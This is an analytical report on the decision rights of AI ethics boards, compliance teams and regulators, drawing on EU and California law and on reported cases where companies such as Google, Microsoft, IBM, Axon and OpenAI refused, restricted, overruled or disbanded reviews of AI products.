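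The company writes this assessment itself. If it concludes that the risk would remain high despite its safeguards, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before starting. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can take another six if the case is complex. A privacy team that rates the remaining risk as medium avoids the consultation and a delay of up to 14 weeks, which leaves plenty of room for the symbolic compliance that Waldman describes.

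The authority can act even if a company hasn't consulted it. Under Article 58, it can order changes to the processing or ban it, temporarily or permanently. A company that defies such an order can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for skipping the assessment or the consultation is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. The invented company with a turnover of €50 billion would face at most €2 billion for defying a ban and €1 billion for skipping the assessment or the consultation.

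The law also requires a business to appoint a data protection officer if its core activities involve monitoring people, or handling sensitive data about them, on a large scale. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Managers may not tell her how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. Employees on internal ethics committees seldom have this protection.

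But the data protection officer only advises. The company must ask for her opinion on the impact assessment and may reject her advice, although guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities recommend that it record its reasons. The law may discourage companies from giving her a veto. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if her other duties require her to determine the purposes and methods of data processing. An officer who decided which products could launch might come close to determining both.

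The law makes the data protection officer the regulator's point of contact within the company. An executive who rejects her advice therefore knows that she can speak to the regulator and that investigators may later read her objection.

### The EU AI Act's bans and pre-market checks

The AI Act's bans leave companies less discretion. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited a short list of practices, including social scoring, collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and most emotion inference at work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face the lower of the two. Amendments adopted in 2026 added a ban, effective this month, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

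The camera-free scoring software isn't on that list, because it doesn't infer emotions from people's bodies or faces. But the Act classifies it as high-risk because it evaluates workers. Before selling such a system, a company must manage its risks, document how it works, arrange for human oversight and check that it meets all the requirements. The company must then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

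For employment software and most other listed uses, the company carries out this "conformity assessment" itself. Some biometric systems need approval from an outside body, as do many AI functions in products that already face independent checks, such as medical devices.

The 2026 amendments also postponed these duties:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First list of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
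| Listed high-risk uses, such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that launches the scoring software in spring 2027 can therefore skip the check. It also has a reason to launch before the duties begin, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly.

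Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. National authorities will also be able to order it to correct, withdraw or recall a system within 15 working days.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by fining a developer up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, or by requiring it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

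### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers set their own risk thresholds. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks that describes how it sets thresholds, reduces risks and decides on releases.

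A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it gives no official the power to block a release. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Using the same arithmetic as in the earlier hypothetical launch, it would take at least 200 violations for the fines to cancel the gain from a product worth $200 million.

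Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Suppose one developer promises not to release a high-risk model until its safety officer has signed off, and another writes that it "may consider" a delay "as appropriate". If both release such a model without sign-off, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so developers may have a legal incentive to draft vaguely. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about a framework, but the second developer has said nothing false.

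### The decision rights compared

Italics mark inferences from how the organisation works in general.

| Body or official | What triggers a review | Who decides | Who can overrule | If the company ignores the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, sensitive uses | Risk to life opportunities, safety or human rights | Office of Responsible AI advises; senior leadership decides novel cases | *Chief executive* | *Internal discipline* |
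| Microsoft, frontier models | High or critical capability score | Executive Officers or delegates | *Chief executive or directors* | *Internal discipline* |
| IBM, Responsible Technology Board | Higher-risk or listed use | The board | *Policy Advisory Committee* | *Internal discipline* |
| Google, Launch Review forum | Model release at Google DeepMind | The forum | *Senior management* | *Internal discipline* |
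| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | New model's risks | Chief executive, after the group's advice | Safety and Security Committee | No penalty for rejecting advice |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | *The committee's own concern* | The committee | *Not the chief executive* | *Attorney general may sue* |
| Anthropic, model releases | *New model* | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 framework | *Directors* | *Directors may replace executives* |
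| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | *Concern about a director* | Trustees, for four of seven seats | *Nobody, unless the trust's terms change* | *Lawsuit over the seat* |
| Data protection officer | High-risk use of personal data | Company, after the officer's advice | Management | Possible written record for investigators |
| Data protection authority | Consultation, complaint or own inquiry | The authority | Courts | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
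| National authority under the AI Act | Suspected breach | The authority | Courts | Up to €35 million or 7% for bans; €15 million or 3% for high-risk duties |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Suspected breach of a published framework | A court, if the attorney general sues | Higher courts | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Whether compliance teams borrow their power

The table suggests that a compliance team can stop a project mainly because a regulator could punish the company for going ahead. If so, the team should lose power when the regulator does.

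The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties allows a fairly clean comparison, because the law changed while the lawyer and the software stayed the same. Under the original timetable, a lawyer who objected to the scoring software in early 2027 could have called its sale illegal. Under the new one she can't, but she can still rely on the GDPR, so she has lost only some of her power. The data protection officer's position also fits the idea that this power depends on the law, since legislators protected the officer's job but gave the power to ban processing to the data protection authority.

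Microsoft's safety framework suggests that new laws can change a company's documents without giving its reviewers more power. Microsoft lists the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York as reasons for its February 2026 revision. The revision added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the capabilities Microsoft tracks. But the company is still researching how to test models for both and how much risk to accept, so neither has a threshold that could halt a release. Microsoft also states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

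Compliance teams get their power from the law and from anyone who can invoke it, not only regulators. Google's licence reviewers can hold up software because the owners of outside code used in it could sue. Under the AI Act, importers and distributors will have to check that a high-risk system carries the CE mark before they sell it. An employee who refuses to sign the declaration of conformity could therefore block sales through them even if no authority investigates.

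Bodies that judge safety or ethics can also have legal backing. Under an agreement with a state official, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may halt a model that breaks no law and passes the company's own tests. In a dispute over a valuable model, that committee has a stronger position than a compliance officer whose only legal argument is a possible $1 million fine.

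## Projects that ethics committees are reported to have stopped

The best public evidence that ethics committees use their power to refuse projects comes largely from one news story. In September 2021, Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* revealed several vetoes and restrictions at Google, Microsoft and IBM, based on interviews with the people who ran AI ethics there. The interviewees knew what had happened, but they chose which cases to describe and had reason to show that their committees mattered. Reuters quotes no rejected clients or overruled product managers.

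### Google Cloud's credit-scoring deal

In September 2020 a financial company asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud already had banks such as HSBC and Deutsche Bank as clients, and it expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The value of this deal is unknown.

The proposal went to "Lemonaid", an internal ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who review potential deals. The committee voted unanimously against it in October, after weeks of discussion. They objected that the system would have to learn from past data. If lenders unfairly rejected black applicants in the past, a model trained on their decisions may do the same. Deleting race from the data may not help much, because an applicant's postcode can carry similar information.

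American law had banned lenders from discriminating by race or sex since the 1970s, but that duty fell mainly on the lender, and no law stopped Google from building the model. The committee therefore probably stopped a deal that a compliance lawyer would have approved, subject to some fairness tests and a contract that made the client responsible for its lending.

The committee also barred all other deals involving creditworthiness until its concerns were resolved. This probably mattered more than the vote, since it left sales staff no reason to bring in similar clients. The committee told them that Google Cloud hoped to build credit products someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough, so the ban was formally a delay with no end date. It was still in force when Reuters published its story eleven months later, but it is unclear how long it lasted after that.

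This is the most convincing of the reported vetoes because Reuters gives the month, the vote and the reason, and quotes from the policy the committee sent to staff. A company would find it hard to invent all these details, though it could still exaggerate how close it had come to signing.

### Emotion recognition at Google

In 2020 Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide ethics panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services that read people's emotions. Jen Gennai, who led the company's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so such software could be insensitive.

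Google Cloud had offered a related service since 2015, which labelled photos of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. In 2021 a second committee at Google Cloud, "Iced Tea", began reviewing it. Reuters does not report the result. The service apparently stayed on sale during the review, whereas the council had stopped new services outright.

According to Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, the Iced Tea committee examined general building blocks that many customers could use, and Lemonaid examined systems for a single customer. As an example of the second kind, Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, described a customer that wanted to monitor callers to its support centres with software that would estimate their stress from their breathing rate and tone of voice. Google avoided the project because the danger of racial or ethnic bias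 was too great. Kahn doesn't report a vote, so it is less certain that the committee itself made this decision.

Moore also said that Google had been wary of building software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment, because a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents, or managers might use it against a union. This doesn't mean that Google stopped the project, and it may have built the software later.

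Google now sells products that detect emotion in callers' voices. In April 2025 one of its product directors announced call-centre software with "the ability to understand emotions", according to CX Today's *Google debuts its next generation customer engagement suite* (2025). Google Cloud advertises AI voice agents that interpret a caller's tone, emotion and pace, and can "automatically de-escalate stressful support calls". Developers have to switch this feature on, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*.

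The new product differs somewhat from the one Google turned down. Suppose a caller speaks fast and loudly, as everyone in her family does, and the software wrongly classifies her as angry. The earlier system would have given the call centre a false estimate of her stress. The new product might instead answer her in an oddly soothing voice, which is less likely to harm her. But both systems have to infer feelings from a voice, and both could do this less accurately for some ethnic groups than for others.

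Better speech models may have reduced that bias, in which case the refusal only delayed the work until the reason for it was gone. Google may also have loosened its standards, since it revised its AI principles in early 2025. Either way, the council's hold on new emotion-reading services no longer covers those that analyze voices.

The EU's ban on most emotion inference at work protects employees but not customers who phone a call centre. However, Google can't lift the ban by changing its own policy.

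### Microsoft's two-year debate over copied voices

Microsoft developed software, later sold as Custom Neural Voice, that can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. People losing their speech can use it to keep a synthetic version of their voice, but others could use it to make a politician appear to say something false.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, whose members included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, debated the company's voice-cloning product for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft then released it fully in February 2021, with restrictions. A customer has to apply, choose from a set of acceptable uses and get approval from a team trained in the company's AI policy. The speaker has to consent. Technical controls are also meant to ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice, which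 makes it harder to copy a stranger's voice from old recordings.

The two years of debate may not have delayed every sale. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the product had gone through several reviews as it "progressed to broader availability", so some customers probably had access to it before the full release. AT&T and the insurer Progressive were using it by 2023. Microsoft hasn't said how much revenue it lost by limiting access.

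Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still lists the voice product under limited access, and customers may not use it to impersonate political figures in a way that could mislead the public. Conditions on use like these may be easier for a company to keep than a full refusal because it can still sell the product.

A company's ethics committee doesn't restrict what other companies offer, so a customer whom Microsoft rejects may go elsewhere. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists the ability to "replicate a custom voice per session" among the features of its voice agents.

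### Two refusals to recognise faces

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined. Its co-chair, Christina Montgomery, told Reuters that manual checks would be enough and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep people's photos for an AI database.

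Montgomery was also IBM's chief privacy officer. The board's reasoning resembles the GDPR's test of necessity and proportionality, so a privacy team could have reached the same answer under that law. The case is therefore little help in judging whether an ethics board stops more projects than a compliance team would.

IBM announced six months later that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service. The refusal therefore remained in place longer than the product, at least at first. IBM may also have given up very little by refusing, if it was already thinking of leaving the market.

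Microsoft refused a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on officers' body and dashboard cameras during patrols. The Sensitive Uses reviewers considered this premature because recognising faces in uncontrolled conditions is technically difficult, and they thought public debate and new laws should come first.

In this case, the lack of a law was part of the reason for refusing. Bill Foster, a US congressman, told Reuters that technology companies might choose to stay out of some sensitive areas until there were clear rules. Such a refusal could end once legislators set rules, even if those rules permit the technology. By 2025 Microsoft was offering facial recognition to government agencies that met strict criteria, though not necessarily for patrol cameras.

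### What the refused projects had in common

| Project | Who decided | Revenue at stake | Law at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, Google Cloud, 2020 | Lemonaid: about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Deal unknown; market expected to reach billions a year | Lenders could not discriminate; no ban on building the model | Ban on similar deals still in force in September 2021 |
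| New emotion-reading services, Google, 2020 | Advanced Technology Review Council: over a dozen top executives and engineers | Unknown | No specific US or EU ban | Google now sells voice agents that respond to emotion |
| Caller stress, Google Cloud, by January 2022 | Probably Lemonaid | Unknown | EU ban on emotion inference at work only proposed later | Google now sells a similar capability |
| Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft, 2021 | Sensitive Uses panel, after consulting the president | Unknown | No general US or EU ban on copying voices | On sale with limits, which still applied in 2025 |
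| Fever detection, IBM, 2020 | AI Ethics Board: about 20 department leaders | Unknown | Privacy law in some places; no general ban | IBM announced the end of its face-recognition service |
| Police cameras, Microsoft, by 2023 | Sensitive Uses reviewers | Unknown | Reviewers thought new laws were needed | Some government agencies can use Microsoft's face recognition |

Four of the six projects were requests from a single customer. Refusing such a request costs a company a sale, but it doesn't discard a year of engineering work or delay a launch. The council's decision on emotion also concerned new services. Custom Neural Voice was the closest to a finished product, and Microsoft released it with conditions. None of the six was a flagship product such as Google's search engine or Microsoft Office.

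These cases are good evidence that an ethics committee can turn down business at an early stage, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a product the company depends on. A committee may never have tried to stop one, or it may have tried and failed, and its head would have had little reason to tell a reporter about the failure.

Most of these decisions came before the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, so the committees weren't applying it, though they may have expected something like it. Reuters links the creation of ethics committees in 2017 and 2018 to growing political and public scrutiny of AI. Executives who feared new laws could have seen a few refusals as an easy way to show that the industry was behaving well. The companies told Reuters that they would welcome clear but flexible regulation.

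Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, thought transparent and independent ethics committees could be the best solution, but he didn't think they were realistic. All the committees in these cases were made up of the companies' own staff.

### How many projects Microsoft refuses

Microsoft publishes the most figures on its ethics reviews. These figures show how much work its reviewers do, but the sections about the reviews don't include the number of projects the company refused.

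| Period | Sensitive Use cases | Generative AI reviews | Number refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | Over 600 | Not given | Not given |
| 2023 | 300 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | No total given | Over 1,300 | Not given |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | Nearly 2,500 | Not given |
| 2019 to June 2026 | Over 1,900 | Not given | Not given |

Some of the reported figures are for completed reviews and others are for submissions, a few of which may not have needed a full review. Even so, the workload has clearly grown. Microsoft handled roughly 150 sensitive cases a year up to May 2023 and about three times as many in the latest year.

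The police deal was the only refusal Microsoft named in its 2023 account. The table is consistent with Microsoft having refused 1% of its 1,900 sensitive cases (19 projects) or 20% (380), so it doesn't show how often the company refuses projects.

The projects Microsoft describes alongside these figures all reached customers, usually with conditions. One in the 2024 report is Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks. Microsoft says the reviewers and the product team agreed to show analysts potentially harmful content only when they ask for it. The agreement changed the design but doesn't seem to have ruled out anything the team wanted, so it wasn't a halt.

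Another reviewed product, Smart Impression, drafts the concluding section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being added to a patient's record until the radiologist had approved them. The approval requirement is a firmer limit, because a hospital can't use the software to replace the radiologist's final check.

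Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went on general sale in June 2026. Microsoft says it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Some managers would probably have paid for the employee evaluations, so the limit counts as a condition on use. It isn't clear whether the reviewers demanded it or the product team had planned it from the start.

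Microsoft picked these examples, so they can't show how often a review ends in refusal. The known cases suggest that refusals are most likely among custom projects for individual customers, which made up nearly 30% of the latest year's sensitive cases, or about 130 projects. The number of these projects that Microsoft turned down would be more informative than the total number of reviews.

The review figures may also miss projects that engineers drop after checking Microsoft's internal list of restricted uses. To prepare for the AI Act, Microsoft added the Act's bans to this list and surveyed its engineering teams to find products that might involve a banned practice. Under its newest rules for deploying other companies' AI applications, a project in a restricted category cannot proceed. Because the list now includes the Act's bans, Microsoft's responsible AI staff will turn away some projects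 that its lawyers would have had to refuse anyway.

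## Ethics boards and teams that were dissolved, overruled or bypassed

The companies that let ethics committees refuse a few deals could also dissolve or ignore those committees, and technology companies have done both. These are different events, though press reports often treat them as the same. A company may close a team that never opposed a product, or overrule a board that then continues its work. A closure shows that the reviewers had little protection, but only a recorded objection followed by a release would show that the company shipped something against their advice.

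### Google's external council and DeepMind's health panel

In 2019 Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to guide its AI work, but the council lasted only eight days. Its power was advisory and vaguely defined. Candelon and colleagues note that Google planned four unpaid meetings a year and left it unclear which projects the members would monitor, whom they would report to and which executives would act on their advice.

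Google scrapped its AI ethics council days after forming it, following a dispute about its members. Google employees campaigned publicly against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. Another member had already resigned, and the presence of a drone company executive revived worries about military uses of AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ‘ethics board’ days after it was formed*. Google said the council "can't function as we wanted" and promised to find other ways of getting outside advice.

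The end of Google's external council is poor evidence about how Google treats an objection to a product. The dispute wasn't about a product, and the council is unlikely to have reviewed one in eight days. Candelon and colleagues blame the council's design, but a clearer remit wouldn't have settled the argument about James. Google's internal committees survived, and one of them held back new emotion-reading services the following year.

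DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, made Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested a kidney injury. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to scrutinise its health work. The panel could question staff, commission its own research and publish its findings, but it couldn't stop a project.

In its 2018 report, the panel raised the concern that DeepMind might gain too much power over the hospitals that used its products. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It closed the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one. Hospitals kept using Streams, and Google announced in 2021 that it would retire the app.

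The panel could criticise DeepMind in public, and it was dissolved just as a much larger company took over the Streams app. It doesn't seem to have asked DeepMind to withdraw Streams, so the company didn't overrule it on a launch.

### Teams cut at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's responsible AI team studied the company's algorithms and recommended changes. In 2021 it tested the software that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview, after users had complained that it favoured white faces. The researchers found a modest bias towards women and white people. Twitter then stopped cropping most photos automatically in its phone app, which counts as a withdrawal after release.

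Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut the team about a week later, along with roughly half of the workforce. The team had won its best-known argument, and there is no sign that a dispute over a product caused the cut.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but it had no veto. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation, and that Microsoft had then cut the rest in a round of 10,000 layoffs. An executive had told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

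This team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could hurt artists' livelihoods by imitating their styles. Its suggestions included blocking requests that named a living artist. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft didn't do this and released the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo.

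Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI after the cuts, and the number of Sensitive Use reviews has grown since. But product designers lost colleagues who could raise a problem before the formal review.

In 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethicists who advised on possible harms from new products. In late 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. Neither team is known to have had a veto, and no dispute over a particular product came to light in either case. Both times, Meta said the work would continue elsewhere in the company.

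It is hard to know whether the work continued. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's giants don't need ethicists any more"; 波波夫, 2026), a commentary from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes Meta's ethical review after the break-up as a rubber stamp, but offers little evidence. It also blames the change for the departure of Chloé Bakalar, who had led Meta's AI ethics programme. But *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that she joined OpenAI only in August 2025, nearly two years after the break-up.

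Reviewers who are moved into product teams hear about projects earlier and may be able to fix a problem before anyone has to refuse approval. But they then report to the manager whose launch they might want to delay.

### OpenAI's disbanded safety teams

OpenAI has disbanded at least three teams concerned with the long-term safety of AI since 2024. None of them could block a release.

OpenAI's Superalignment team researched how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

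The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work on policy independently. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its small Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, moved to another post and had left OpenAI by August.

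Leike lost an argument about resources and priorities, but he didn't publicly name a model that OpenAI had released over his team's objection. OpenAI kept releasing models after each closure, and its Safety Advisory Group continued to assess them. The closures may have weakened that assessment by reducing the research it could draw on, but there is no direct evidence that any of the three teams would have prevented a release.

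### Axon's board and two police products

Brundage had left an ethics board once before, when he and eight other members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned in June 2022. Axon is an American company that makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for police. Its board is the most useful case of an outside board because the company first followed its advice and then bypassed it.

Axon's ethics board was advisory. Its 13 members had backgrounds in fields including computer science, policing, privacy and civil liberties (Henriquez, 2022, *Axon Ethics Board members resign*).

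In 2019 the first report from Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed, and the company left it out of its cameras. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes Smith as saying at the time that face matching has technical limits and "raises serious ethical concerns".

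This is a well-documented success for an advisory board. Smith, Axon's chief executive, later wrote that police agencies had wanted the feature, so Axon probably gave up some sales. But he seems to have partly shared the board's doubts already, so the case isn't a hard test of the board's influence. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that Axon also kept studying the technology.

The second dispute was about a drone armed with a Taser. After considering it for more than a year, the board voted eight to four against even a limited pilot study. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop the drones to stop mass shootings. He had promoted the idea since 2019. He compared the drones, which could be installed in schools in advance, to a building's fire sprinklers.

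The board had never considered this use, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). It had rejected a pilot for a narrower one. The new plan also put surveillance cameras in and around schools, to give the drone's operator early warning and a view of the scene. The members objected to the cameras as well, Fortune (2022) reports.

Smith went ahead with armed drones after a majority of the board had advised against them, and he announced a much broader plan without asking for the board's advice. The nine members who resigned complained mainly that he hadn't consulted them. In the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they wrote that the announcement had "bypassed Axon's commitment to consult" them. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said that Smith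 was "jumping over the head of the board".

Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board were resigning, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith called it unfortunate that they had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for military and police use, but the purchase doesn't mean Axon has revived the armed drone.

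The vote alone didn't stop Smith. The resignations probably had more effect, because they showed schools, police departments and investors that most of Axon's own advisers considered the plan irresponsible. Other critics were attacking the plan at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the effect was due to the board.

Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras equipped with it. Up to 50 officers wore them until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The cameras photographed people within about four feet of an officer, and a cloud service compared the images with those of 6,341 people the police had already flagged. Officers got no alerts during the trial, according to Malwarebytes, although the eventual purpose is to alert them.

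Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, presents the trial as consistent with the 2019 decision because Axon had said "not yet" and was now resuming its evaluation. He calls the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. But Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

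Smith has a fair point about the advice. The board objected to face recognition in 2019, when it was unreliable, and the technology has improved since. The board's advice held the product back for six years, a long delay in this industry. But most of the members who set that condition had resigned over the drones, so they had no formal part in judging whether Axon had met it.

### The Bing test in India

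Axon's board could only advise. Any major release of OpenAI's models was supposed to need approval from a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, but Microsoft once bypassed the board.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022. Kokotajlo said some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The safety board hadn't approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the story appeared, it confirmed that a small test had used an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. The board later approved it.

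It isn't known who at Microsoft decided to start the test or whether they realised that it needed approval. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a busy search team overlooked the requirement or deliberately evaded it. Microsoft's confirmation still makes this the best-supported example of a company bypassing a body with the power to refuse.

Nobody had asked the board for its opinion, so this is not an example of a product released against an objection. The test went ahead, and Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023. Microsoft said a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved that launch.

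Kokotajlo's larger complaint was that the discovery had no effect on the wider release. If the software had refused to send the model to Indian users until a board member entered an approval, the test couldn't have started by mistake. Instead, the board relied on Microsoft's staff to tell it what they were doing.

### OpenAI's wellbeing council and the adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes an advisory role in which members would give advice and pose questions, while the company would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". Some members had already had a small influence on OpenAI's parental controls, when the company consulted them on which controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose child might be in distress.

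Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He hadn't warned employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

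The company briefed the council in January. All eight members opposed the plan, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also reports. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense attachments to the chatbot. OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns, and it continued the work.

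OpenAI had overruled the council at that point, but in early March it postponed the launch indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

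Besides the advisers' objection, there were at least four other reasons for this retreat:

- **Illegal content.** OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers trained them on it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
- **Age checks.** Software guessed each user's age, and at times it took about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so an error rate that high could have let in some 12 million of them.
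- **Staff objections.** Some employees questioned whether the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. Others warned of compulsive use and of users seeking ever more extreme content.
- **Money.** Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

Outside experts also disagreed about the cause. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, pointed to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health. Gus Hurwitz, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, saw the retreat primarily as "a pure business decision". OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and was focusing on business products, which supports Hurwitz's reading. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users'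 deaths, so it had legal, commercial and ethical reasons to retreat.

The council may have helped by giving worried employees and investors a well-argued case from recognised experts. Its advice alone wasn't enough to stop the work, since OpenAI received it in January and continued. If the age checks had been accurate and the expected revenue large, OpenAI would probably have launched the feature despite the eight objections.

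### Timnit Gebru and a paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research group, which studied the social effects of AI. Gebru had no power over any of the company's products. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the known problems of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text. Google was already using its own large language model in its search engine.

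Simonite's (2021) account of the dispute, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, relies partly on Gebru's memory and notes. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's downsides, and the paper had passed the company's internal review. In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru that a group including product leaders found it unacceptable. Gebru had to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Her manager received a list of the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it aloud to her but not send it. According to the list, the paper painted too bleak a picture of the technology, and Google had engineered all its own uses to avoid the problems described.

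Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and made the review process more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed a group of female colleagues, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the email. Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said she had been fired. Dean said the paper was below standard and hadn't gone through the proper approval process.

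Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents. According to Simonite's sources, she had used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. The group had lost both its leaders within three months, though Google didn't dissolve it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of large language models. It warned about the whole class of systems and wasn't part of a review that could have blocked a launch. Google kept using large language models and later built much of its business around them.

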